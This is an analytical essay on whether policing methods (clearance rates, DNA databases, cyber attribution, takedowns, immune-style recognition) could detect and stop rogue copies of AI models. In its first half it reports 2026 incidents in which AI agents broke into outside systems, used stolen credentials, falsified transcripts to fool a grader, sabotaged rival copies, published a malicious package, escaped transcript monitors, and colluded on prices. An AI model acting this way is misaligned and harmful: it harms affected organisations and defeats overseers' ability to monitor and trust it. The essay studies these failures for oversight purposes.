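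Refusals on ethical grounds were rarer still. The agents generally understood that Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked in their reasoning whether attacking it was ethical. One acknowledged the problem but continued, reasoning that its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that declined to take part, after it noticed another agent's work on Hugging Face and judged it malicious. A second agent could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines but held back because of the ethical risk, though it kept using credentials it had no right to use.

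In another case, an agent asked the board whether it could email a real researcher, from an account the agents had broken into, to request access to private data. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. The agent that objected to deceiving a person by email had probably joined the attack on the company.

Nearly all the agents had the same weights, but they had seen different messages and reasoned their way to different conclusions, so one refused what hundreds of others accepted. A defender can't count on such refusals, since one refusal doesn't stop an attack by 700 agents. These differences also mean that a developer who tests a few copies and finds them well behaved has learned less about the rest than they might expect from the identical weights.

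### When copies get in each other's way

In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an experiment in which copies of the same model had conflicting goals. According to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, the researchers told three copies to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). At the start, none of them knew that the others existed. The researchers then left them to work for four hours.

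Each copy concluded that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The copies disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly found and stopped their rivals' work. Some planted harmful code and disguised it as another copy's work, and some used self-replicating programs. TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* quotes Anthropic describing the agents as "increasingly aggressive". In some runs one copy shut the others out and took control, while in other runs the copies gave up.

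In many other runs, the copies worked out that they had received contradictory instructions, stopped fighting and wrote down what they had done. In some cases they also asked for a human to step in. Copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of their runs, while older models, such as Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, more often settled the conflict by force or left it unresolved. But Anthropic's most advanced models often locked their rivals out before making peace, according to SecurityWeek, and a truce is easier to offer once the rival is locked out.

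The experiment shows that shared weights alone are not enough to make copies of an AI act as one. Three copies of one model did not recognize at first that their quarrel was with their instructions rather than each other. But such quarrels are not reliable protection, because the newest model nearly always overcame them within four hours, and rogue copies that wanted the same thing might have nothing to quarrel about.

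Compatible tasks probably explain much of the difference between the two cases, but the models also came from different companies, and OpenAI's agents had a message board and had learned to collaborate, while Anthropic's discovered each other through damage to their work. A better test would give copies of one model compatible tasks in some runs and conflicting tasks in others, and change nothing else. In both incidents, the agents used illegitimate means to pursue tasks that people had given them. Neither the incidents nor the better test would show how copies would treat each other if training had given all of them the same lasting goal opposed to human control, such as avoiding shutdown.

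### Infiltrators, informants and records

Trust would also depend on whether copies could tell friends from infiltrators. On July 13 one of OpenAI's agents admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, which lets a reader check that two messages come from the same sender. By the end of that day 19 identities had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent accepted a signature without checking it. Even a valid signature would not have revealed an infiltrator, because a police spy can sign messages too.

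A developer could be unusually good at infiltrating a group of rogue copies. It has the weights, so it could run another copy of the same model with instructions to join the group and report on it, and this copy would write and reason much like the others. Criminals guard against infiltrators by demanding that newcomers commit an act the police would not, and rogue copies could do the same. OpenAI's agents had no such test. A newcomer could read the board, pick up the tools and start work within minutes, which is partly why the group grew so fast and would also have made it easy to infiltrate.

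But the infiltrator might change sides. Wijk and colleagues faced a mild form of this problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, to read the transcripts. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose records it was reading, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive. They did not catch it lying, but could not rule out that it had.

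None of the agents informed on the others either, though a search of their transcripts found between three and six that had considered alerting a human. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, while others saw no way to do it. The first reason may be hard to change without changing how developers train their models. Developers could address the second by giving every agent a way to reach a person and telling it when to use it. This would take little effort and might have produced an informant, though an agent that thinks its peers are helping it pass has little reason to report them. Police can offer a gang member a shorter sentence for informing, but nobody knows yet what incentive would work on a copy.

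The agents' records were better evidence than most informants could give. The agents had chosen efficiency over secrecy to a degree that few drug traffickers would risk, posting their plans, discoveries and stolen credentials where every other agent could read them. OpenAI also had transcripts of most agents' actions and reasoning. Using the posts and transcripts, Wijk and colleagues could trace nearly every message in a sample of 100 to the agent that had sent it. Some agents had learned to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained such changes, but all the changes that the researchers found were small and easy to spot. The agents had meant to fool the grader and rarely thought about human investigators.

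Investigators had these records because the agents were running on OpenAI's computers. The company also paid for the compute, and the agents could not replace the copies that stopped on July 12, so the group shrank. A rogue AI running elsewhere might have neither weakness. It might also need to communicate less. SecurityWeek describes another Anthropic test in which agents in a simulated market began to agree on minimum prices within a few rounds, and kept matching each other's prices after the researchers removed their means of communication. Human companies sometimes do this too, but copies of one model have an advantage because they tend to make the same decision in the same situation. If they could coordinate this way on something more serious than prices, investigators might have no messages to intercept.

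## How much does enforcement depend on physical evidence?

Police can often identify a criminal because he has a body, even though they seldom have his messages or a record of his reasoning. A body is in one place at a time, so footage of a man in Leeds at noon clears him of a noon robbery in London. It sheds skin, hair and sometimes blood, which can place him at the scene. Its fingerprints and DNA stay the same for life, so a thief who changes his name and moves to another city can still be matched to fingerprints police took when he was 19. When police jail him, no copy of him remains free.

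Copies of an AI model can work in thousands of places at once, and none of them leaves bodily traces. Someone can delete one copy and start another under a new name, and stopping one doesn't affect the others. How much harder this would make enforcement depends on how much police work relies on offenders having bodies.

### How often police identify the offender

American police count a crime as cleared when they have arrested and charged someone for it, or when they know who did it but cannot make an arrest, for example because the suspect has died. In 2025 they cleared 47.4% of reported violent crimes and 17.4% of reported property crimes, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). The clearance rate for murder was higher. *Murders in 2025 Were Likely Solved at the Highest Rate This Century* (2026), by the crime analyst Jeff Asher, estimates it at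 about 66.5%, using the monthly figures that police departments send to the FBI. The rate was about 50% in 2021 and 2022.

Police clear a much smaller share of thefts. New York City figures for what appears to be the first quarter of 2025 show 10,298 grand larcenies (the more serious thefts) and 1,428 cleared by arrest, or about 14%. For stolen vehicles, the share was just under 10%.

Police put more effort into murders, but they also start with a better list of suspects. In FBI data on about 13,700 homicide victims in 2025, just over half were killed by a relative or someone else they knew, and 18% were killed by strangers. In most of the remaining cases, police did not know the relationship. A detective can begin with the victim's husband or business partner, but the owner of a stolen bicycle usually has no idea who took it. Asher adds that gun murders tend to be harder to solve, perhaps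 partly because the killer does not have to touch the victim or even come close.

Low clearance rates matter less than they seem to, because thieves repeat themselves. Suppose that each theft carries a 17% chance of identification. The chance that police identify the thief at least once in ten thefts is then

1 − 0.83^10,

or about 84%. This is too optimistic, since skilled thieves run lower risks and victims don't report every theft. But it helps explain how police can miss most thefts and still catch many thieves. The arithmetic depends on one person having committed all ten thefts, so that an arrest for any of them prevents the eleventh. If ten copies of an AI had committed one theft each, catching one copy would prevent nothing that the other nine might do next.

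### What DNA databases add

A DNA database relies on people keeping one identity for life. Police store profiles of known offenders, and a laboratory compares them with traces from crime scenes, so a match can lead police to someone they had never suspected. American states began collecting offenders' DNA in 1988 and later extended their databases to more kinds of offender, each time from a fixed date. Doleac (2017), in *The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime*, used those dates as a natural experiment. Prisoners released just after an extension took effect were much more likely to have to give a sample than those released just before, but the two groups were otherwise very similar.

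In records from seven states, the requirement reduced the share of serious violent offenders with a new conviction within five years by 4.5 percentage points, or 17%. For serious property offenders, the reduction was 2.4 points, or 6%, and the evidence was weaker. Convictions probably understate the effect on crime, since a profiled offender who commits another crime is more likely to get caught.

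These two effects work in opposite directions, so such results are fragile. In an earlier draft, Doleac (2012) found that violent offenders with a profile were *more* likely to return to prison than similar offenders without one, and took this to mean that better detection outweighed deterrence.

Doleac also compared crime rates across states and estimated that the growth of the average database between 2000 and 2010 reduced violent crime by 7% to 45%. That range is too wide to show much beyond the direction of the effect. By her estimates, preventing one serious offence cost less than $600 by adding DNA profiles, about $7,600 with longer sentences, and at least $26,300 with more police officers. She found no clear effect on burglary, possibly because laboratories prioritised violent crime and police often did not collect the burglar's DNA.

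A cleaner test comes from Denmark, which in May 2005 began letting police take DNA from anyone charged with an offence that carried a maximum sentence of 18 months or more. By October the chance that a charge led to DNA registration had risen from 4% to almost 40%. Anker, Doleac and Landersø (2021), in *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders*, compared men aged 18 to 30 whom police had charged before and after the change, 66,911 charges in all. They left out the summer of 2005, when police were short of staff and slow to apply the new rules.

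Before the reform, 15.3% of these men committed another crime within a year for which they were convicted. Registration reduced that by 6.5 percentage points, or 42%. Over three years, the reduction was smaller and only marginally statistically significant, at 4.7 points from a base of 37.5%. The measured effect may have shrunk partly because unregistered men who reoffended were often added to the database too.

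Anker and colleagues separated deterrence from detection by comparing quick charges with slower ones. Danish laboratories took up to four weeks to process most samples, so if police charged a man within three weeks of a crime, the database had almost certainly not led them to him. A fall in these quick charges therefore meant that registered men were committing fewer crimes. Changes in slower charges reflected both fewer crimes and better detection. From this comparison, the researchers estimated that registration raised the share of crimes in which police identified the offender by only three to four percentage points. Yet each 1% increase in the probability of detection reduced crime by about 2.7% over three years.

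So the database worked mainly by making young men think they were more likely to be caught, which agrees with Nagin's view that certainty deters more than severity. This worked because they cared about getting caught, knew that police had their DNA, and could do little to avoid leaving traces. People shed skin cells constantly, and Anker and colleagues point out that removing them from a crime scene would take something like bleaching the room. By contrast, an intruder who controls a computer can sometimes delete its logs with a single command.

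### Tracing an intruder through a network

Computer intruders leave traces, and investigators have become fairly good at interpreting them. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution, which means establishing who or what carried out an act, as a process of gradually reducing uncertainty. Investigators work out how the intruder got in, then what sort of operation it was, and finally who was responsible and why. They often have to go back a step when new evidence turns up, and their answers tend to become less certain as they move from the technical evidence to the motive.

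Investigators of computer intrusions usually begin with technical traces, such as network addresses, malicious programs and the intruder's commands. Unusual code can link one attack to another. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote Stuxnet, a worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and Duqu, a spying program, because the two shared key modules that were not widely available. But many intruders use the same tools, which therefore reveal little about who used them, and a careful intruder can change the times recorded in log files.

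Investigators may learn more from the computers the intruder works from. If he rents a server, the hosting company has registration details and logs. If he uses the same server again, investigators can link the two operations. However, he may have hijacked the computer without the owner's knowledge.

Intruders' behaviour can narrow the search further. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking. The officers' control servers went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, in line with office hours in Shanghai. In another case, Spanish slang in a piece of spyware suggested that native speakers had written it. Rid and Buchanan warn that both kinds of clue are easy to fake. An intruder can work at night or use another country's slang.

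Intelligence from outside the network can fill some of the gaps. After hackers broke into computer networks at the Pentagon, NASA and several universities in the late 1990s, American investigators combined the digital evidence with intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked overhead images of suspect buildings for recently installed communications equipment. They traced the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Few organizations other than states can investigate this way, and states do so only when the damage seems to justify it.

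The last step is a political decision about whether the evidence is good enough to accuse someone. Leaders often have to make it before investigators have finished, and they may be too ready to blame an enemy they already suspected. They may also have to choose between publishing the evidence, which makes an accusation more credible, and protecting its source.

Rid and Buchanan are nevertheless optimistic. A single mistake can expose an attacker who wants to stay hidden, even if, as Hinton said, an attacker needs to succeed only once. The founder of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised the site under a username he also used to ask for technical help, in a post that gave an email address containing his real name. Rogue AIs would make mistakes too, as OpenAI's agents did when they posted stolen credentials on their message board.

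Many of the best clues, though, lead to a person. The security company CrowdStrike traced one hacker's nickname to a photo album, and used the photographs to identify the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. An AI has no working hours, native slang or personal photographs to help investigators identify it. Its coding style might reveal which model it was, but perhaps not which copy, unless developers had given each copy an identifier. Investigators would have to rely more on technical traces and infrastructure, which were never enough on their own to solve the hardest cases.

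### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

In 2026 the AI developers had far better evidence than this, and they were still slow to notice what their agents had done. OpenAI noticed its agents' attack on Hugging Face on July 19, eight days after the main attack began. Its agents had also gained access in June to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI learned of this only in August.

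Anthropic was even slower. It started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, and by July 30 it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

That first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, but it missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

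An attacker that doubled every month would grow 128-fold during a seven-month delay. The Claude models did not multiply, and each worked alone on a hacking exercise, so the delay did comparatively little harm. But the delay occurred even though the company had the records on its own computers, because it had not looked at the right ones.

### What the transcripts made possible

Once the developers knew where to look, they could reconstruct events in more detail than most detectives ever can. For example, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. The model needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the email address. Anthropic could trace its attempts to use credentials for online payment services and to find cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When those failed,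 the model found a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

The transcript also contained the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic largely accepted this at first, and said in July that the incidents were closer to operational failures. It later concluded that the model had explained away strong evidence that the internet was real. Investigators have the same trouble with a suspect's diary, which may be sincere, self-deceiving or written for the police. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read transcripts after the event, they missed the Mythos 5 case because they relied on the model's reasoning and classified the target as simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

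Because Anthropic had the weights as well as the transcript, it could also restart Mythos 5 from chosen points in the incident, change the evidence the model saw and watch how it responded. No detective can do this with a human suspect. Stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference to the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another Anthropic model had stopped its attack in the original incident when it realized that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns. Its restraint may have been luck, which nobody could have learned from the transcript alone.

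A developer would have no such transcript if a rogue AI ran on hardware it did not control. A developer with the same weights could still study how the model tends to behave, but would not know what instructions this copy had received or what it had done. Without the transcript, investigators in the PyPI case would have had a new account, a disposable email address, the package and whatever the 15 affected systems had logged. They might reasonably have started looking for a human criminal.

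They could still have removed the package without knowing who had uploaded it. Hugging Face likewise locked the agents out before anyone had traced them to OpenAI. A defender can often repel an intruder it cannot identify. But to stop the next attack at its source, someone has to find the computers the attacker is running on, and OpenAI and Anthropic never had to search for those.

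## What happened to enforcement when crime went digital?

Online criminals still have bodies, so police could arrest them, but they are often in another country. Police can usually reach the criminals' computers, and sometimes their money, more easily than they can reach the criminals.

The longest American record of online crime comes from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where the FBI collects complaints from the public. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) includes these totals:

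| Year | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 49,711 | $17.8 million |
| 2005 | 231,493 | $183 million |
| 2015 | 288,012 | $1.1 billion |
| 2020 | 791,790 | $4.2 billion |
| 2025 | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion |

Between 2020 and 2025, complaints rose 27% while losses grew fivefold, so most of that growth came from larger losses per complaint. Fraud made up 85% of the losses in 2025. Fake cryptocurrency investments alone cost victims $7.2 billion.

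These figures depend on who complains and what they say they lost. CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) notes that an unknown number of victims never report. The totals are especially unreliable for ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. IC3 received 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $32 million. The FBI warns that this figure is far too low because it normally leaves out lost business, wages and repairs, and because some victims report no loss or go directly to an FBI field office.

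The Crime Survey for England and Wales avoids part of this problem by asking a sample of people about crimes they experienced, whether or not they told the police. Based on the survey for the year to June 2026, ONS, Britain's official statistics agency, estimates that people experienced 9.7 million crimes. Fraud accounted for 4.5 million and computer misuse, such as hacking into someone's email, for another 817,000. Together they made up about 55% of the total, which excludes sexual offences and stalking. Theft had fallen to 2.7 million incidents, from 11.6 million in 1995.

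Not every form of online crime has grown, though. Fraud was 34% higher than in the 2017 survey, but computer misuse was 54% lower, even after a sharp rise in the latest year. The survey leaves out crimes against businesses, so it misses most ransomware.

### How rarely police catch anyone

British police have not reassigned enough officers to match the shift to digital crime. According to The Independent, forces in England and Wales had 866 economic crime officers in March 2021, or 0.64% of their workforce. Even if that number had since grown by a third, each officer would face about 4,000 frauds a year. Fraud and computer misuse offences rose by 88% over five years, while the number of staff assigned to them rose by 31%, according to a law firm's analysis of official data reported in *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England* (Knowles, 2026).

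Money is only part of the explanation. *Beyond resources*, a study based on interviews with 24 experienced British officers, found that police often regard fraud as less harmful than violence and unappealing to investigate. Victims don't press them much either, reporting less than a third of frauds according to the Police Foundation, a British think tank. According to National Technology News' *Police Foundation calls for revamp of UK fraud strategy*, the think tank's report also found that police investigate only 3.5% of frauds and that about 1,000 fraudsters receive prison sentences.

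The 2018 report *To Catch a Hacker*, from the American think tank Third Way, estimated that 0.3% of the cybercrime incidents reported to IC3 led to an arrest, and perhaps 0.05% of all incidents, including unreported ones. Both estimates were rough, because American agencies kept no records that linked complaints to arrests.

The nearest recent equivalent is British and covers only fraud. The Independent reported that police received 1,214,639 fraud reports in the year to March 2024, and 3,641 of them led to a charge. That is also 0.3%, but the match is a coincidence because the two figures cover different crimes and outcomes. The British figure understates the risk to an individual fraudster, because one charge can stop hundreds of frauds.

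Repeat offending helps the police catch online fraudsters much less than it helps them catch thieves. If each fraud carries a 0.3% risk of being caught, ten frauds carry a risk of about 3%, compared with roughly 84% for ten thefts, and a fraudster would have to commit around a thousand to reach 95%. Some online fraudsters do commit thousands, but the calculation assumes that every fraud carries some risk, and a fraudster protected by his own government may face almost none.

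### Copied tools, rented ransomware and safe havens

Unlike a burglar, who has to break into each house himself, a hacker can copy a working program for free and use it against thousands of companies. Schneier argues in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021) that computers increase the speed, scale and scope of hacking. Police gain less from catching one hacker if others have copies of his program. In 2025, the FBI learned of 63 new ransomware variants through its Internet Crime Complaint Center.

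Renting spreads the tools further. The ransomware group LockBit wrote the software and ran the website where it threatened to publish stolen files. Other criminals, known as affiliates, broke into the victims' networks and usually kept about 80% of any ransom. LockBit could therefore grow without hiring anyone or trusting its affiliates much. It asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, partly to keep out police and journalists. American prosecutors say LockBit attacked more than 2,500 victims in at least 120 countries and collected at least $500 million.

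This arrangement gets around several of the limits that kept Reuter's New York bookmakers small, but it still requires trust. In early 2024 an affiliate of ALPHV, another ransomware group, attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments across the United States. The company paid $22 million. ALPHV's operators apparently kept all of it and shut down. The affiliate, who could not sue them, complained on a criminal forum that they had cheated him.

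Borders protect online criminals even when investigators know who they are. Police in Ohio can't arrest a man in Moscow, and asking the Russian authorities is unlikely to help, since Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens. Many Russian-speaking groups avoid provoking their host governments. LockBit's software, for example, checked a computer's language settings and shut down if they were set to Russian.

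Some governments do more than tolerate cybercriminals. In 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) said that Russian intelligence services had ordered the criminal group Evil Corp to carry out cyberattacks and espionage against NATO countries. The NCA also said that the leader's father-in-law, a former officer of Russia's security service, the FSB, used his contacts to protect the group.

A government can also withdraw its protection. In January 2022, Russia arrested several members of the ransomware group REvil at America's request. Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later, and the cooperation soon ended.

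Some offenders are hard to reach because they work where the state is weak or corrupt. Much cryptocurrency investment fraud comes from compounds in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, where criminal groups force trafficking victims to carry out the scams. India, by contrast, has helped the FBI pursue fraudulent call centres. Investigators from the two countries have run 27 joint operations since 2022, leading to more than 475 arrests. The effort is still small, given that the FBI received over 80,000 complaints about the same kinds of fraud in 2025 alone, but it shows that distance matters much less when both governments want an arrest.

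### What takedowns achieved

In February 2024 the NCA, the FBI and agencies from several other countries took control of LockBit's systems in Operation Cronos. They seized 34 servers, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and obtained keys that could unlock victims' files. Police in Poland and Ukraine arrested two people. The NCA also used LockBit's website to publish what it had learned, and affiliates who logged in found a message that investigators had their details.

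LockBit had a new site running within a week. But the NCA said in May that LockBit's active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69 and its average monthly attacks in Britain had dropped by 73%. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that payments to LockBit fell by about 79% in the second half of 2024.

The damage to LockBit's reputation probably mattered more than the lost servers, which it could replace in days. Investigators had found data that victims had paid LockBit to delete, which made paying look less worthwhile. They also identified the group's leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian. The United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on him in May 2024, so a victim who paid LockBit might be breaking the law. By the end of that year, LockBit was reportedly letting newcomers register for $777.

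LockBit survived, however, and in 2025 it was still seventh on the FBI's list of most reported ransomware variants. Many of its former affiliates had moved to competitors, so an estimate based on LockBit alone would exaggerate what Operation Cronos achieved. Total ransomware payments are a better measure.

Chainalysis first estimated that ransomware payments worldwide fell 35%, from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. It later raised the 2024 figure to about $892 million, after identifying more of the criminals' accounts, and put 2025 at about $820 million. The 2025 figure may also rise, so the latest decline is uncertain. Ransomware groups claimed about 50% more victims in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that they attacked more organizations but a smaller share paid. Better backups and a greater reluctance to pay probably contributed to the decline in payments, and nobody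 can say exactly how much of it was due to the police.

Many ransomware groups pay other criminals to get malicious software onto victims' computers, so disrupting one supplier can hinder several groups. Operation Endgame, led by European police forces, targeted these suppliers. In May 2024 police took down more than 100 servers and arrested four people. A second round in May 2025 took down about 300 servers and led to international arrest warrants for 20 suspects, and a third that November took down more than 1,000 servers. These counts measure police activity, not how much crime it prevented. Bumblebee, one of the programs disrupted in the first round, was back within five months, and police had to target it again in the second. DanaBot, a target of the second round, returned in about six months.

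Researchers have measured the effects of enforcement much better for attack-for-hire services, also called booters. For a few tens of dollars a month, a customer can have a website flooded with traffic until it stops working. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Ben Collier, Daniel Thomas, Richard Clayton and Alice Hutchings compared five years of attack records with the dates of police action. Court cases had no consistent effect, even when widely publicized. Closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. In December 2018 the FBI closed 15 booter sites at once and charged several people, and attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks.

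The NCA also ran a much cheaper campaign for about six months from late 2017, buying search advertisements that told young people in Britain that booters were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets continued to rise. The comparison can't rule out other causes, but an effect is plausible because many booter customers were teenagers who may not have known they were committing a crime.

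*Assessing the Aftermath* (Collier et al., 2025) examines a larger series of takedowns that began in December 2022. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, but they lost 80% to 90% of their visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40%, but only for about six weeks. A second wave in May 2023 had little effect on the number of attacks, though some operators left the business.

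Police therefore have to repeat takedowns every few weeks or months to keep attacks down. They probably have the resources to do this against a few dozen booters, but it would be much harder against an attacker that learned from each takedown or could start a thousand replacement sites as easily as one.

### Stopping the money

Banks can sometimes stop a fraud without knowing who is behind it. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze funds in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion in attempted thefts, and the banks froze 58% of the money. In one case, the FBI had an account frozen in March after a fraud against an elderly victim in Missouri. The following month a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognized the account and alerted the city's bank, which recalled the payment.

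The money has to be frozen quickly because fraudsters soon move it, sometimes through dozens of accounts. The frozen funds were only about 3% of all losses reported to IC3 that year, and the FBI had more success with bank transfers than anyone can expect with cryptocurrency that has already left an exchange. Still, freezing funds doesn't depend on finding or deterring a person, so it could also work against an AI that needed to use the banking system.

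Governments are relying more on this kind of prevention. The UK government's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* emphasizes disrupting the tools and systems that criminals use, partly through an Online Crime Centre where public bodies and companies share data. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people to warn them that they were losing money to cryptocurrency scams, and 78% had not realized it.

### What AI has changed

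The FBI linked AI to 22,364 complaints in its 2025 data and $893 million in losses, about 4% of the total. The true share is probably higher, since victims often can't tell whether a message or voice came from an AI.

AI has since given individual hackers abilities that used to require a team. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes criminals and spies the company caught using its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. Some people working alone sustained campaigns against many victims at once. In one case, probably linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours. In another, an attacker went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

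AI can also help attackers recover from detection. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malicious software and to rewrite the software until it went undetected. In the past, defenders who learned to recognize a tool forced its owner to spend time and money on a new one. Anthropic thinks such automation could, at least in theory, shift that burden back to the defenders.

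These cases are not a fair sample, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones it had found, can see only misuse of its own models, and has a commercial interest in showing that its safeguards work. But the FBI has described a similar change. In November 2026 it issued an alert about ARTEX, a freely available program that uses several AI agents to test a network's defences. According to the alert, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), criminals with little expertise had been using ARTEX since at least August to attack many targets at once. In some intrusions, they went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

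The developer removed ARTEX from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8, but other people had already copied and modified it. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) cautions that nobody knows how many of these belonged to criminals. It also says that a much-quoted figure of 2,250 targets in one campaign refers to attempted sign-ins, not confirmed breaches.

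Anyone can copy ARTEX for free, but it needs an AI model to run. It can connect to models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. These companies can cut off customers they catch misusing their services, and criminals have responded by stealing other customers' access. Amazon's security researchers recorded attackers, probably using ARTEX, searching for login keys to commercial AI models and using stolen ones to pay for further searches. Cutting off access would not stop a criminal running an open-weight model on his own computers.

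People still ran the operations that Anthropic described. They chose the targets and reviewed what their agents had stolen, and they made mistakes. One French-speaking hacker exposed the address of his own server while running an online shop for stolen card details. Police can look for someone like him, and may arrest him when he travels or spends the money. American prosecutors accuse Rostislav Panev of writing software for LockBit. Israel, where he was living, arrested him in August 2024 and extradited him to the United States the following year.

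Enforcement against online crime is much weaker than enforcement against burglary, but it still has some effect, partly because authorities can name, sanction and arrest human offenders. If a rogue AI had no human operator, police could still seize servers and freeze accounts. But the booter studies, in which the operators had reason to fear prison, suggest that seizures alone might disrupt it for only a few weeks.

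## How does a body recognize invaders, and could anyone recognize a rogue AI copy?

A bank can freeze a stolen payment without knowing who stole it, because it knows which account received the money. The immune system doesn't need names either, but it has to tell the microbes and infected cells it should attack from the tens of trillions of healthy cells it should spare. Immunologists call this self/non-self recognition. Either kind of mistake can kill, since a missed infection may spread and an attack on healthy cells may damage the heart.

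### How the body selects its T cells

T cells are white blood cells that kill infected cells or direct other immune cells. They can't look inside a cell, so they check samples of its proteins. Nearly every cell in the body cuts some of its proteins into short fragments and displays them on its surface, attached to molecules of the major histocompatibility complex (MHC). A healthy cell displays only fragments of the body's own proteins. A cell infected with a virus also displays viral fragments, and a T cell whose receptor binds tightly to one of them can kill the cell.

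Each developing T cell builds its own receptor by cutting and rejoining pieces of DNA at random, because nobody could inherit a separate receptor gene for every possible microbe. Estimates of how many different receptors this could produce range from about 10^8, in *A model-informed approach to assess the risk of immune checkpoint inhibitor-induced autoimmune myocarditis*, to 10^20, in *Recent advances in understanding RAG deficiencies*. Even the lowest estimate is about 5,000 times the number of human protein-coding genes. Some T cells will therefore probably fit a microbe that no human has met before.

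Random assembly also produces receptors that bind fragments of the body's own proteins. The thymus, an organ behind the breastbone, removes many of the T cells that carry these receptors. Young T cells there meet other cells that display such fragments. A T cell that can't bind to MHC at all is useless and dies. One that binds too strongly to the body's own fragments usually dies too, which immunologists call negative selection. The rest go out into the body.

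A T cell can slip through if it never meets the fragment it recognizes. *Theories and Quantification of Thymic Selection* describes how Müller and Bonhoeffer estimated this risk. If a share *P* of the displaying cells carries enough of a given fragment, and a T cell meets *n* of those cells, the chance that it escapes is

(1 − P)^*n*.

Suppose a T cell meets 500 displaying cells. If 1% of them carry the fragment, the T cell has about a 0.7% chance of escaping removal. If only 0.1% carry it, the chance is about 61%, so the thymus is bad at removing T cells that attack rare proteins. One protein that is scarce in the thymus is a component of heart muscle, and T cells that recognize it circulate in the body. Other mechanisms usually restrain them. Some cancer drugs, called checkpoint inhibitors, loosen those restraints so that T cells attack tumours more vigorously, and in a few patients the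 T cells attack the heart too.

### Foreign or dangerous?

For decades, most immunologists agreed with the virologist Frank Macfarlane Burnet that the body attacks whatever is foreign and tolerates whatever is its own. But researchers who injected animals with a foreign protein usually had to add bacterial products to get a strong response. Charles Janeway called this "the immunologists' dirty little secret". In 1989 he proposed that the immune system evolved to respond specifically to infectious organisms. He thought it recognized molecular patterns that are common in microbes but absent from the body, as *Immunological Paradigms, Mechanisms, and Models* explains. The cells that display protein fragments to T cells would detect these patterns and give the T cells a second signal to attack.

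Later discoveries supported him. In 1996 Jules Hoffmann's group showed that fruit flies need a gene called Toll to fight fungal infections. Two years later, Bruce Beutler's group identified a related receptor in mammals that detects lipopolysaccharide, a component of the outer membrane of many bacteria. These receptors belong to innate immunity, the part of the immune system that a person inherits ready-made.

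Janeway's theory did not easily explain why the body rejects transplants even when they carry no microbes. It also did not settle why people tolerate the billions of gut bacteria that carry the same patterns as harmful ones. *An integrated view of immunological tolerance* criticizes Janeway and his colleague Ruslan Medzhitov for relying on the thymus to remove the T cells that would attack the body. If some of these cells escape, as they do in the heart example, an infection could give them the second signal too.

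In 1994 Polly Matzinger offered a rival account, the danger model, under which the immune system responds to signals from damaged cells and foreignness matters little. This would explain why a mother's body tolerates a fetus, which is partly foreign to her. Pradeu and Cooper (2012), in *The danger theory*, compare what the three theories predict, following a table of Matzinger's:

| What the body meets | Self/non-self theory | Janeway | Matzinger |
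|---|---|---|---|
| Its own cells, harmless | No response | No response | No response |
| Its own cells, dangerous | No response | No response | Response |
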